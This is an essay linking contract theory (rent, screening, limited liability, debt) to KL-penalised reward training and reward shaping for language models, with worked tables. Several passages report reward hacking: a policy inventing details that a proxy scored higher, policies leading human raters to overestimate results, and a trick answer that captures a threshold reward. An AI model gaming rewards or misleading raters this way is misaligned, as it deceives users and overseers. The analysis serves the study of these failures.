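A poor measure of output is one reason to weaken an incentive. Economists give another that applies even when the principal measures output perfectly. Getting more output can mean leaving the agent a larger rent, so the principal may accept less output to pay less. This second reason applies to training only if the designer has some rent to save.

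### Why a buyer orders too little

Laffont and Martimort derive the trade-off from a model in which a principal orders goods without knowing the agent's production cost. Suppose a firm buys *q* parts that are worth *4q − q²/2* dollars to it, so one more part is worth about *4 − q* dollars. The supplier's cost per part is either 1 or 2 dollars, with equal probability, and only the supplier knows which.

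The efficient order is the quantity at which another part is worth exactly what it costs, which is 3 parts from a cheap supplier and 2 from a costly one. If the firm knew the supplier's cost, it would pay the cheap supplier 3 dollars for 3 parts, or the costly one 4 dollars for 2 parts. Neither supplier would earn rent, and the firm would gain 4.50 dollars with the cheap supplier or 2 dollars with the costly one, an average of 3.25 dollars.

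When the cost is hidden, the firm can offer both orders and let the supplier choose. But a cheap supplier would choose the small order, because it pays 4 dollars for parts that cost 2 to make. To get 3 parts from this supplier, the firm has to match that 2 dollars of profit by paying 5 dollars instead of 3.

The cheap supplier's rent equals the difference in unit cost, 1 dollar, times the number of parts in the costly supplier's order. The firm can therefore reduce the rent by shrinking that order.

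| Costly supplier's order | Cheap supplier's rent | Firm's gain from cheap supplier | Firm's gain from costly supplier | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| 1.5 | 1.50 | 3.00 | 1.88 | 2.44 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 3.50 | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 4.00 | 0.88 | 2.44 |
| 0 | 0 | 4.50 | 0 | 2.25 |

The firm does best to cut the costly supplier's order from 2 parts to 1, which halves the rent. The first small cut loses the firm almost nothing, because the last part was worth barely more than it cost, while the rent falls in proportion to the cut. The cheap supplier still makes the efficient 3 parts, since changing that order would save no rent.

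If a supplier is low-cost with probability *p*, the firm should shrink a high-cost supplier's order until one more part is worth *2 + p/(1 − p)* dollars. Once *p* passes two-thirds, the firm should stop buying from high-cost suppliers, even though the trade would benefit both sides.

The rent also depends on timing. Suppose the firm signs the contract before the supplier learns its own cost, and the supplier cares only about average profit. The firm can then offer the two efficient orders at 5 and 4 dollars and charge the average rent, 1 dollar, in advance. It gains 3.25 dollars on average, the same as if it had known the cost.

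### Rent from hidden effort

Hidden effort can also create rent, even when the principal knows everything about the agent's costs. Suppose a project succeeds 75 per cent of the time if a worker makes an effort and 25 per cent of the time otherwise, and the effort costs the worker 1 dollar. A bonus for success has to be at least 2 dollars, because effort raises the chance of earning it by only 50 percentage points. With a 2-dollar bonus, the worker receives 1.50 dollars on average, so the rent is 0.50 dollars.

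A fine would remove this rent. If the worker received 1.50 dollars for success and paid 0.50 for failure, effort would still be worthwhile and average pay would be 1 dollar. A worker with no savings cannot pay the fine, which is why Laffont and Martimort call the extra pay a limited-liability rent. The rent shrinks as the worker's savings grow.

This rent also leads to distortion. If effort is worth 1.20 dollars to the firm, it is worth more than it costs the worker, but the firm would have to pay 1.50 dollars to get it, so it does not buy it.

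### The same ingredients in training

The firm cuts the costly supplier's order because every dollar of rent is a dollar it loses. If it counted each dollar of rent as a loss of only *w* dollars, the best order would be *2 − w* parts, and the distortion would disappear when *w* was zero. Laffont and Martimort note that *w* would be zero for a planner who cared equally about both sides, because rent only moves money between them. It is also zero for a designer, who loses nothing by giving a higher reward. Similarly, if bonuses were free, the firm in the effort example would ask for effort whenever it was worth more than 1 dollar.

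The designer still counts the harm κ, but as a cost of the behaviour itself, like a production cost, so setting β equal to κ creates no distortion.

A policy also has no outside option. A supplier's rent is whatever it is paid above the lowest amount it would accept, but a policy has no lowest acceptable reward, so there is no natural baseline for measuring its rent.

The policy also does not pick from a menu of contracts, because the training program applies one reward function to every answer. A designer could build something like a menu into the task by having the model state the probability *p* that its answer is right and giving it a reward of *1 − (p − c)²*, where *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Statisticians developed formulas of this kind for paying weather forecasters and other experts, and Laffont and Martimort count that work among the early studies of hidden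 information.

Under this formula, a model's best report is its true chance of being right. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time earns 0.91 on average, and one that is right half the time earns 0.75. The extra 0.16 looks like the cheap supplier's rent, since it goes to whoever has the better information. Someone paying forecasters in dollars might accept less accurate reports to save some of it, but a designer has no reason to, because the reward isn't money.

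DeepSeek offers a real menu of effort levels, but customers choose from it. They pay money and know better than the developer how much an answer is worth to them, so the trade-off between rent and distortion could well appear in the prices.

Economists find trade-offs between rent and distortion even when the agent's cost looks like a KL penalty, as it can in the model by Mattsson and Weibull. *Moral Hazard and the Optimality of Debt* (Hebert, 2018) studies a similar agent who has sold investors a claim on the results, and finds that the loss from poor incentives depends on the variance of what the investors receive. If they always received the same amount, the agent would bear all the consequences of its choices and there would be no loss. But an agent with limited liability cannot promise a fixed payment when results may be bad. In both models the two sides divide real money, so the cost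 function alone does not explain why the trade-off disappears in training.

### A surplus that nobody pays

The training objective's value at the best policy, β·log Z, looks like rent because it matches the surplus that the worker kept in the linear contract.

In the example with terse and detailed answers, the best policy scores β·log Z = 1.295 after the KL penalty, and a policy that never changed would score 1.2. If staying the same counts as the outside option, the policy's rent would be 0.095. The designer can remove this rent by subtracting 0.095 from every score, which leaves the best policy unchanged. The subtraction corresponds to charging a worker upfront. A worker without savings could not pay that charge, but the designer can lower scores by any amount.

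The size of this surplus is also arbitrary. If the designer doubles both the rewards and β, the best policy stays the same but β·log Z rises to 2.59. Doubling both a worker's pay and effort cost would make the worker better off and the employer poorer, but in training nobody gains or loses from the change.

Ordinary training therefore involves no rent in the strict sense. Rent could arise if an AI system could refuse a task or keep something for itself. Participants in the forum debate about principal-agent economics suggested that this rent might be extra computing power for the system to use for its own purposes.

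The trade-off between incentives and insurance disappears as well. A risk-averse worker demands higher average pay to accept a risky bonus. In Laffont and Martimort's approximation, this adds 0.375 dollars to the cost of effort in the 75-and-25 per cent example for each unit of risk aversion. A policy is not risk-averse, so the extra cost is zero.

Variation in reward can help, because the policy can gain more by making high-scoring answers more common when the reference policy's answers differ more in score. If the reference policy's rewards are normally distributed, β·log Z equals their mean plus *Var(r)/(2β)*.

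### Calling unbacked reward rent

Wang and colleagues, in their 2026 study of rent-seeking, use "rent" in a different sense, borrowed from research on tariffs and monopolies that began with the economist Gordon Tullock in the 1960s. A company that lobbies for a tariff gains at its customers' expense, and economists call that gain a rent. The money spent on lobbying is an additional loss because it produces nothing.

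In this comparison, the policy is the company, the proxy reward model is the regulator, and the gold reward is social welfare. The rent on an answer is its proxy reward minus its gold reward. Wang and colleagues call a fall in gold reward from its peak a deadweight loss, the economists' term for value that is lost to everyone. Because gold reward levelled off in their runs instead of collapsing, they conclude that the rent was "mostly a transfer".

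That conclusion is hard to accept literally, because a transfer takes from one party what it gives to another. Customers pay for a tariff through higher prices, but nobody has less because a reward model scored an answer too high. The plateau may still have involved a loss, since the extra training used computation and moved the policy further from the reference.

The measure also combines proxy gains and quality losses, which matter differently to a designer. When the original Qwen policy invented details about something that did not exist, the Qwen proxy scored the answer 0.46 higher than an honest one, while the gold reward was 1.12 lower. The extra rent was 1.58, most of it lost quality. If another change, such as adding bold headings, raised the proxy reward by 1.58 and left the gold reward unchanged, the extra rent would be the same but users would lose nothing.

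The Llama proxy gave the Qwen policy's inventions no advantage over honest answers, yet by this definition they carried an extra rent of 1.12. In contract theory, rent is something the agent receives, so the policy earned none by inventing.

Some unbacked reward doesn't affect training. Even before any optimisation, each proxy gave slightly more unbacked reward to answers from its own model family than proxies from other families did. This was close to a fixed bonus on every answer, which does not change the best policy, and it did not make the proxy noticeably easier to exploit.

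Unbacked reward is still a useful measure of exploitation because it shows how far the scores have diverged from true value. But it harms the designer only in some cases, such as when exploiting the reward lowers quality. For example, the model might invent facts instead of answering honestly, or pad its answer with tokens it needs for checking its work.

Rent also harms the designer when it misleads evaluation. Suppose two training runs each gain 2 points of proxy reward, but 41 per cent of one gain and 66 per cent of the other are unbacked, the two ends of the range Wang and colleagues found. The true gains are then 1.18 and 0.68, and a designer who compares the runs by proxy reward might release the worse model. A designer who knew these percentages could correct for them, but measuring them requires the gold reward.

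Human judges can make the same mistake. AXRP's *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024), an interview about training on human feedback, discusses policies that do well by making people overestimate their results. Emmons counts this as inducing false beliefs if people overestimate what the system did and also rate it higher than they would have rated the best policy. Human overestimates are more harmful than a reward model's wrong scores, because the designer relies on people's judgement to discover that the scores are wrong.

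### One penalty weight for good and misleading prompts

A designer who has no rent to save may still have to accept a weak incentive, because one value of β usually applies to every prompt. For example, suppose the proxy is good on half the prompts, where each extra point of reward comes with one extra point of true value, and misleading on the other half, where each extra point of reward comes with a loss of half a point. In the terms used for the best β, the regression slopes of *V* on *r* are 1 and −0.5. Suppose also that, on every prompt, reward and true value are jointly normal, reward has a variance of 1, and each nat of change does harm κ = 0.1.

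If the designer can tell the prompts apart, they should set β to 0.1 on the good ones and leave the misleading ones out of training. Otherwise, only the average slope, 0.25, matters. The best incentive power, 1/β, is then 2.5, a quarter of the best power for the good prompts alone, so β should be 0.4.

| Choice of β | Gain on good prompts | Gain on misleading prompts | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
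| 0.1 on good prompts, no training on the rest | 5.00 | 0 | 2.50 |
| 0.4 on all prompts | 2.19 | −1.56 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 on all prompts | 5.00 | −10.00 | −2.50 |

The best common β gives only an eighth of the gain from separate weights. It lets training change the policy too little on the good prompts and still makes results worse on the misleading ones. If 90 per cent of the prompts were good, a common β would achieve 80 per cent of the gain from separate weights. If only a third were good, the average slope would be zero and the designer should not train on this reward.

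The loss from using a common β is much smaller when the proxy is merely weaker on some prompts. In the earlier example, where the slope was 0.9 for mathematics problems and 0.2 for essays, a common β would achieve 71 per cent of the gain from separate ones if there were equal numbers of the two kinds of prompt.

Economists would call the common β pooling, which means giving different types of agent the same contract. The firm in the parts example could also pool, by offering every supplier 4 dollars for 2 parts, but it would gain only 2 dollars, compared with 2.50 from a menu that includes the smaller order. Economists call using such a menu screening, because the suppliers' choices reveal their costs. An order of 3 parts for 4 dollars covers a cheap supplier's costs but would lose a costly supplier 2 dollars, so only the cheap supplier would choose it.

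A designer cannot screen prompts this way. Suppose the program let the policy choose between β = 0.1 and β = 0.4 for each prompt. The best attainable objective would be 5 points above the average reward at β = 0.1 and 1.25 points above it at β = 0.4. These figures are the same for good and misleading prompts, because they depend on the proxy reward and not on true value. A policy that maximised the objective would therefore always choose 0.1, and the designer could not use its choices to tell good prompts from misleading ones.

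The designer therefore has to learn about the prompts in some other way, such as having people check a sample of answers of each kind. Even if a classifier labelled nine prompts in ten correctly, training only on those it labelled good, with β at about 0.12, would raise the average gain from 0.31 to 1.81.

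## The best reward schedule for a policy that pays for deviating

The designer can also keep β fixed and redesign the reward, rather than tuning β for a fixed reward. Wang and colleagues, in their paper on reward shaping, find that even a designer who knows the true value exactly should usually reward something other than that value. They treat the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The leader chooses the reward function that leads to the highest average true value. The follower is a policy under a KL penalty, so it multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

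In their example, the reference policy gives a left-leaning answer to a political question 90 per cent of the time and a neutral answer 10 per cent of the time. The left-leaning answer is worth 1 to the user, the neutral one is worth 2, and β is 1.

| Reward for left-leaning, neutral | Share of neutral responses | Average true value | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| equal | 10% | 1.10 | 0 |
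| 1, 2 (the true values) | 23% | 1.23 | 0.07 |
| 0, 3 | 69% | 1.69 | 1.00 |
| 0, infinite | 100% | 2.00 | 2.30 |

Setting the rewards equal to the true values barely changes the policy, because the reference policy puts most of its probability on the worse response. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so rewards of 0 and 3 have the same effect as the true values with β = 1/3. With two responses, redesigning the reward is therefore equivalent to changing β.

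An infinite reward would be best for this user, but Wang and colleagues keep every reward between 0 and a cap *B* to restrain reward hacking. Their example has no flaw for the policy to exploit, so it doesn't help in choosing the cap.

### Why the best schedule is all or nothing

Suppose the designer raises the reward of one response *y* by a small amount ε. Its weight grows by a factor of about 1 + ε/β, which adds *π(y)·ε/β* to its probability. Rescaling then takes the same total amount from all responses, in proportion to their probabilities. If *m* is the policy's current average true value, the average changes by

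*(ε/β)·π(y)·(V(y) − m)*

Raising a response's reward helps the designer if the response's true value is above the policy's current average, and hurts if it is below. The best schedule therefore gives the maximum reward, *B*, to responses above a threshold and 0 to those below it. The threshold is the policy's average true value under that same schedule.

For example, let β be 1 and *B* be 2, and suppose the reference policy gives responses worth 0, 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 60, 25, 14 and 1 per cent.

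| Rewards for responses worth 0, 1, 2, 3 | Average true value |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.56 |
| 0, 0.67, 1.33, 2 | 1.05 |
| 0, 0, 0, 2 | 0.71 |
| 0, 0, 2, 2 | 1.30 |
| 0, 2, 2, 2 | 1.16 |

The fourth schedule is the best. Its average of 1.30 lies between 1 and 2, so exactly the responses worth more than the average receive the full reward. A response worth 1 gets nothing, even though it beats the original average of 0.56, because the new average is above 1. Rewarding only the best response does badly because that response is so rare. With a cap of 6, that schedule would be the best, because the reward would be large enough to make the response common.

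To find the threshold for a real prompt, Wang and colleagues draw a sample of answers from the reference policy and solve

*Σ w·(V − m) = 0*

for *m*, where the sum runs over the sampled answers and the weight *w* is exp(B/β) for answers at or above *m* and 1 for the rest. They prove that, for the full reference distribution, the corresponding average falls steadily as *m* rises. A simple search can therefore find the only solution.

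### What the cap stands in for

The theorem gives the policy's movement no cost of its own. In the political example, suppose each nat does real harm κ = 1. The true values then give a net result of 1.16, while rewards of 0 and 3 give 0.69, which is worse than no training at all. If the designer counts this harm, the best policy multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(V/κ). The policy responds to a reward *r* by multiplying them by exp(r/β), so the best reward is

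*r = (β/κ)·V*

This is the true value, rescaled. An all-or-nothing reward is best only when the limit applies to the rewards and not to the divergence.

In the four-response example, the best capped schedule reaches an average of 1.30 with a divergence of 0.46 nats. The true values, with β lowered to about 0.95, reach 1.38 with the same divergence. A designer who wants to keep the policy near the reference would do better to limit the divergence directly.

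Wang and colleagues justify the cap by proving that the divergence cannot exceed *T·B/β* when their method steers a response of up to *T* tokens. This bound is loose. For 128 tokens, a cap of *B* = 10 and β = 2, it is 640 nats, while policies moved only 112 to 261 nats in the 600-step training runs on rent-seeking.

The cap seems to help in practice, though. In one test, when Wang and colleagues lowered β from 2 to 0.5 without a cap, the average reward rose, but GPT-4 rated the answers at least as good as the reference model's in fewer than 40 per cent of comparisons. Capping rewards at 5 or 2 lowered the reward but raised GPT-4's ratings, and with a cap of 2 they saw no reward hacking even at the stronger settings.

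### Tests with language models

Wang and colleagues tested the schedule by steering models during text generation, without changing their parameters. One steering method, ARGS, takes the ten most likely next tokens and raises the probability of those that a reward model scores higher. The other, controlled decoding, trains a small network to predict the reward of the finished answer.

They replaced the jump at the threshold in the theorem's schedule with an S-shaped curve, because with a jump, a tiny change in score can reverse the reward, and many different answers get the same reward. They also capped the weight exp(B/β) at 2 when estimating the threshold, to keep the calculation stable. In the four-response example, where the weight is 7.4, this cap would lower the threshold to 0.8. The schedule would then also reward the response worth 1, and the average would fall from 1.30 to 1.16.

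The prompts came from a dataset about helpful and harmless assistants and from Reddit posts. The table gives the average score from the reward model that defined the user's utility.

| Model and prompts | Steering method | No steering | Plain reward | Shaped reward | Win-tie rate, shaped against plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, assistant | ARGS | 2.76 | 3.23 | 3.33 | 66.7% |
| Qwen, assistant | controlled decoding | 2.76 | 3.09 | 3.23 | 69.0% |
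| Qwen, Reddit | ARGS | 2.95 | 3.26 | 3.40 | 75.3% |
| Qwen, Reddit | controlled decoding | 2.95 | 3.10 | 3.37 | 64.0% |
| Llama, assistant | ARGS | −0.24 | 1.87 | 2.04 | 59.3% |
| Llama, Reddit | ARGS | 1.62 | 2.97 | 3.29 | 66.7% |

The shaped reward scored highest in every setting. Wang and colleagues left out controlled decoding for Llama because it didn't improve on the unsteered model even with the plain reward. The gains under ARGS probably come from the shape of the schedule rather than larger rewards, since the shaped rewards for the ten candidate tokens never covered a wider range than the plain ones. The position of the threshold also mattered. With Qwen and the Reddit prompts, setting it at the average score of the sampled candidates gave 3.30 under ARGS and 3.18 under controlled decoding, compared with 3.40 and 3.37.

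The last column gives the share of comparisons, over 300 prompts, in which GPT-4 judged the shaped reward's answer at least as good as the other method's. The average was 66.8 per cent against the plain reward, and 69.6 and 66.7 per cent against two simpler ways of rescaling rewards. These figures are less impressive than they look, because a tie counts in favour of both methods. If GPT-4 had judged a third of the pairs to be ties, two equally good methods would each have scored 67 per cent. Wang and colleagues don't report wins and ties separately.

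### When rewards cost money

Hebert studies an agent whose cost has the same form and reaches a different answer. An entrepreneur sells investors a security, which is a promise to pay them *S(x)* if the project returns *x*. The payment cannot be negative or exceed the return. After the sale, the entrepreneur chooses the probability of each possible return, at a cost equal to the divergence of those probabilities from a baseline distribution. Investors value future money more than the entrepreneur does, so both sides gain from a larger claim. But the entrepreneur keeps only *x − S(x)*, so a larger claim gives them less reason to improve the project.

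When the divergence is KL, the formula for the best policy explains why the loss from these weaker incentives depends on the variance of the payment. An entrepreneur who kept everything would multiply the baseline probabilities by exp(x/β), giving the ideal distribution *q\**. After the sale, the entrepreneur multiplies them by exp((x − S)/β), giving *q*. The expected return minus the divergence cost then falls short of its maximum by *β·KL(q, q\*)*. Since *q\** is *q* multiplied by exp(S/β) and rescaled, this loss equals

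*β·log E[exp(S/β)] − E[S]*

where both averages are under *q*. If *S* is the same for every return, the two terms cancel and there is no loss. If *S* varies a little, the loss is approximately

*Var(S)/(2β)*

The best security therefore has the least variance for a given average payment. For example, suppose a project returns 0, 10 or 20 dollars with equal probability under *q*. A half share pays investors 0, 5 or 10 dollars, which is 5 on average with a variance of 16.7. A debt of 7.50 dollars pays 0, 7.50 or 7.50, which has the same average but a variance of only 12.5. Debt keeps the payment constant except when the project returns too little to cover it. According to Hebert, no other security that satisfies limited liability has a lower variance for the same average payment.

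Under this debt, the entrepreneur gets nothing from the first $7.50 of return and keeps every dollar after that. Wang and colleagues' schedule also gives no reward below a threshold, but above it the reward is a constant *B*.

The two answers differ mainly because every dollar the entrepreneur keeps is a dollar that investors lose, while the designer loses nothing by giving rewards. Hebert's calculation also counts the entrepreneur's divergence cost as a real loss. If there were no investors to pay, the best contract would give the entrepreneur the true value, *x*. Selling a claim to investors weakens that incentive. A designer who loses nothing from rewards or divergence instead strengthens it, exaggerating differences in value until the rewards reach the cap.

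### Contracts for an agent who can choose any distribution

Hebert's agent can choose any distribution of outcomes, as a policy can. *Flexible Moral Hazard Problems* (Georgiadis, Ravid and Szentes, 2024) studies such agents under a wide range of costs. In older models, where the agent chooses only how hard to work, good contracts pay for outcomes that are evidence of effort. When the agent can choose any distribution, the pay for each outcome has to cover the agent's marginal cost of making that outcome likelier, plus a constant.

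With a KL penalty, this condition becomes

*r(y) = β·log(q(y)/π0(y)) + constant*

where *q* is the policy that the designer wants. This is the formula for the best policy, solved for the reward. Without a cap, the designer can therefore obtain any policy that gives every response some probability. To make the left-leaning and neutral responses equally likely, the neutral one needs log 9, or 2.2, more points of reward when β is 1.

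Another of Georgiadis and colleagues' results, that pay must rise with output, does not carry over to a KL penalty. It assumes that better distributions always cost the agent more, but a KL penalty also penalizes the policy for becoming worse than the reference policy. The analysis does extend to long relationships. In *Risk Sharing and Risk Reduction with Moral Hazard*, Marimon, Wicht and Zavalloni (2025) apply it to repeated lending between an international fund and a government, with a separate incentive condition for each possible outcome.

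*Security Design with Flexible Moral Hazard and Limited Liability* (Krähmer, 2025) keeps the entrepreneur and the investor but allows costs that are not divergences. The best distribution may then include only a few possible returns, and many different contracts can lead the entrepreneur to choose it. In some cases, debt and a plain share of the returns are both optimal. A KL penalty leaves the designer less freedom because the policy keeps some probability on every response the reference policy can give, so the formula sets every reward up to the constant.

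Krähmer also finds that the entrepreneur's rent depends on how quickly marginal costs rise. With a linear cost, the entrepreneur earns no rent and the contract can be fully efficient.

Contract theory also has all-or-nothing rules, but they usually govern how fast pay rises with output. Poblete and Spulber (2011), in *The Form of Incentive Contracts*, study an agent who chooses only how hard to work, and require that pay never fall as output rises or rise faster than output. For each extra dollar of output, the best contract then pays the agent either the whole dollar or nothing. The contract is debt if incentives work best when luck is good, and a capped bonus if they work best when luck is bad.

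Poblete and Spulber limit how fast pay can rise with results because an agent could otherwise secretly borrow money to inflate them. The threshold reward has no such limit, since an answer that scores just above the threshold gets the full *B*. A policy cannot borrow money, but it may find wording that lifts a poor answer's score just past the threshold.

### When the threshold uses a faulty score

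The theorem assumes that the designer knows the true value. In practice, Wang and colleagues use a reward model's score as the user's utility, so the schedule amplifies the model's mistakes as well as its correct judgements. Suppose the reward model ranks the two political responses the wrong way round, and the true values are 2 for the left-leaning one and 1 for the neutral one. The reference policy's average true value is 1.90. Training on the scores of 1 and 2 lowers it to 1.77, and training on 0 and 3 lowers it to 1.31. The stretched rewards reduce the average by about four and a half times as much, and they increased the gain by the same factor when the ranking was right.

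With more responses, the effect of the cap can be abrupt. In the earlier example, one answer in a thousand uses a trick that scores 2 but has a true value of −1, while good answers have a score and a true value of 1. Suppose the designer applies the theorem to the scores.

| B/β | Answers that earn *B* | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | good and trick | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| 4 | good and trick | 0.87 | 0.84 |
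| 6 | good and trick | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 7 | trick only | 1.09 | −0.48 |
| 8 | trick only | 1.52 | −0.72 |

When B/β is 4 or 6, the threshold works much better than using the scores as rewards, which gave an average true value of at most about 0.48, because the trick earns no more than a good answer. The threshold also limits the damage from heavy-tailed errors, since an answer wrongly scored at 1,000 still earns only *B*. But once B/β passes 6.8, the average score exceeds 1, good answers fall below the threshold, and only the trick earns a reward. The average score keeps rising, so it can't be used to detect the failure.

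Wang and colleagues tested the schedule on imperfect scores in two ways. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1 hardly affected the schedule. With Qwen and the assistant prompts, ARGS reached 3.31 with the shaped reward and 3.14 with the plain one. Random noise is an easy test, though, because it has no pattern that steering could exploit.

The other test steered the model with one reward model and scored the answers with another.

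| Steering reward model | Scoring reward model | Plain reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama | Skywork-Qwen | 3.20 | 3.40 |
| UltraRM | Skywork-Llama | −0.97 | −0.66 |
| Skywork-Qwen | UltraRM | −4.58 | −4.52 |

The shaped reward did better each time, but only slightly in the last row. Skywork-Qwen and UltraRM ranked the two answers in a pair differently 40 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for Skywork-Llama and UltraRM. Wang and colleagues suggest that the greater disagreement explains the smaller gain. They leave training a policy on the shaped reward to future work. Training would be a harder test, because repeated updates would give the policy many more chances to find answers that the reward model wrongly scores above the threshold.
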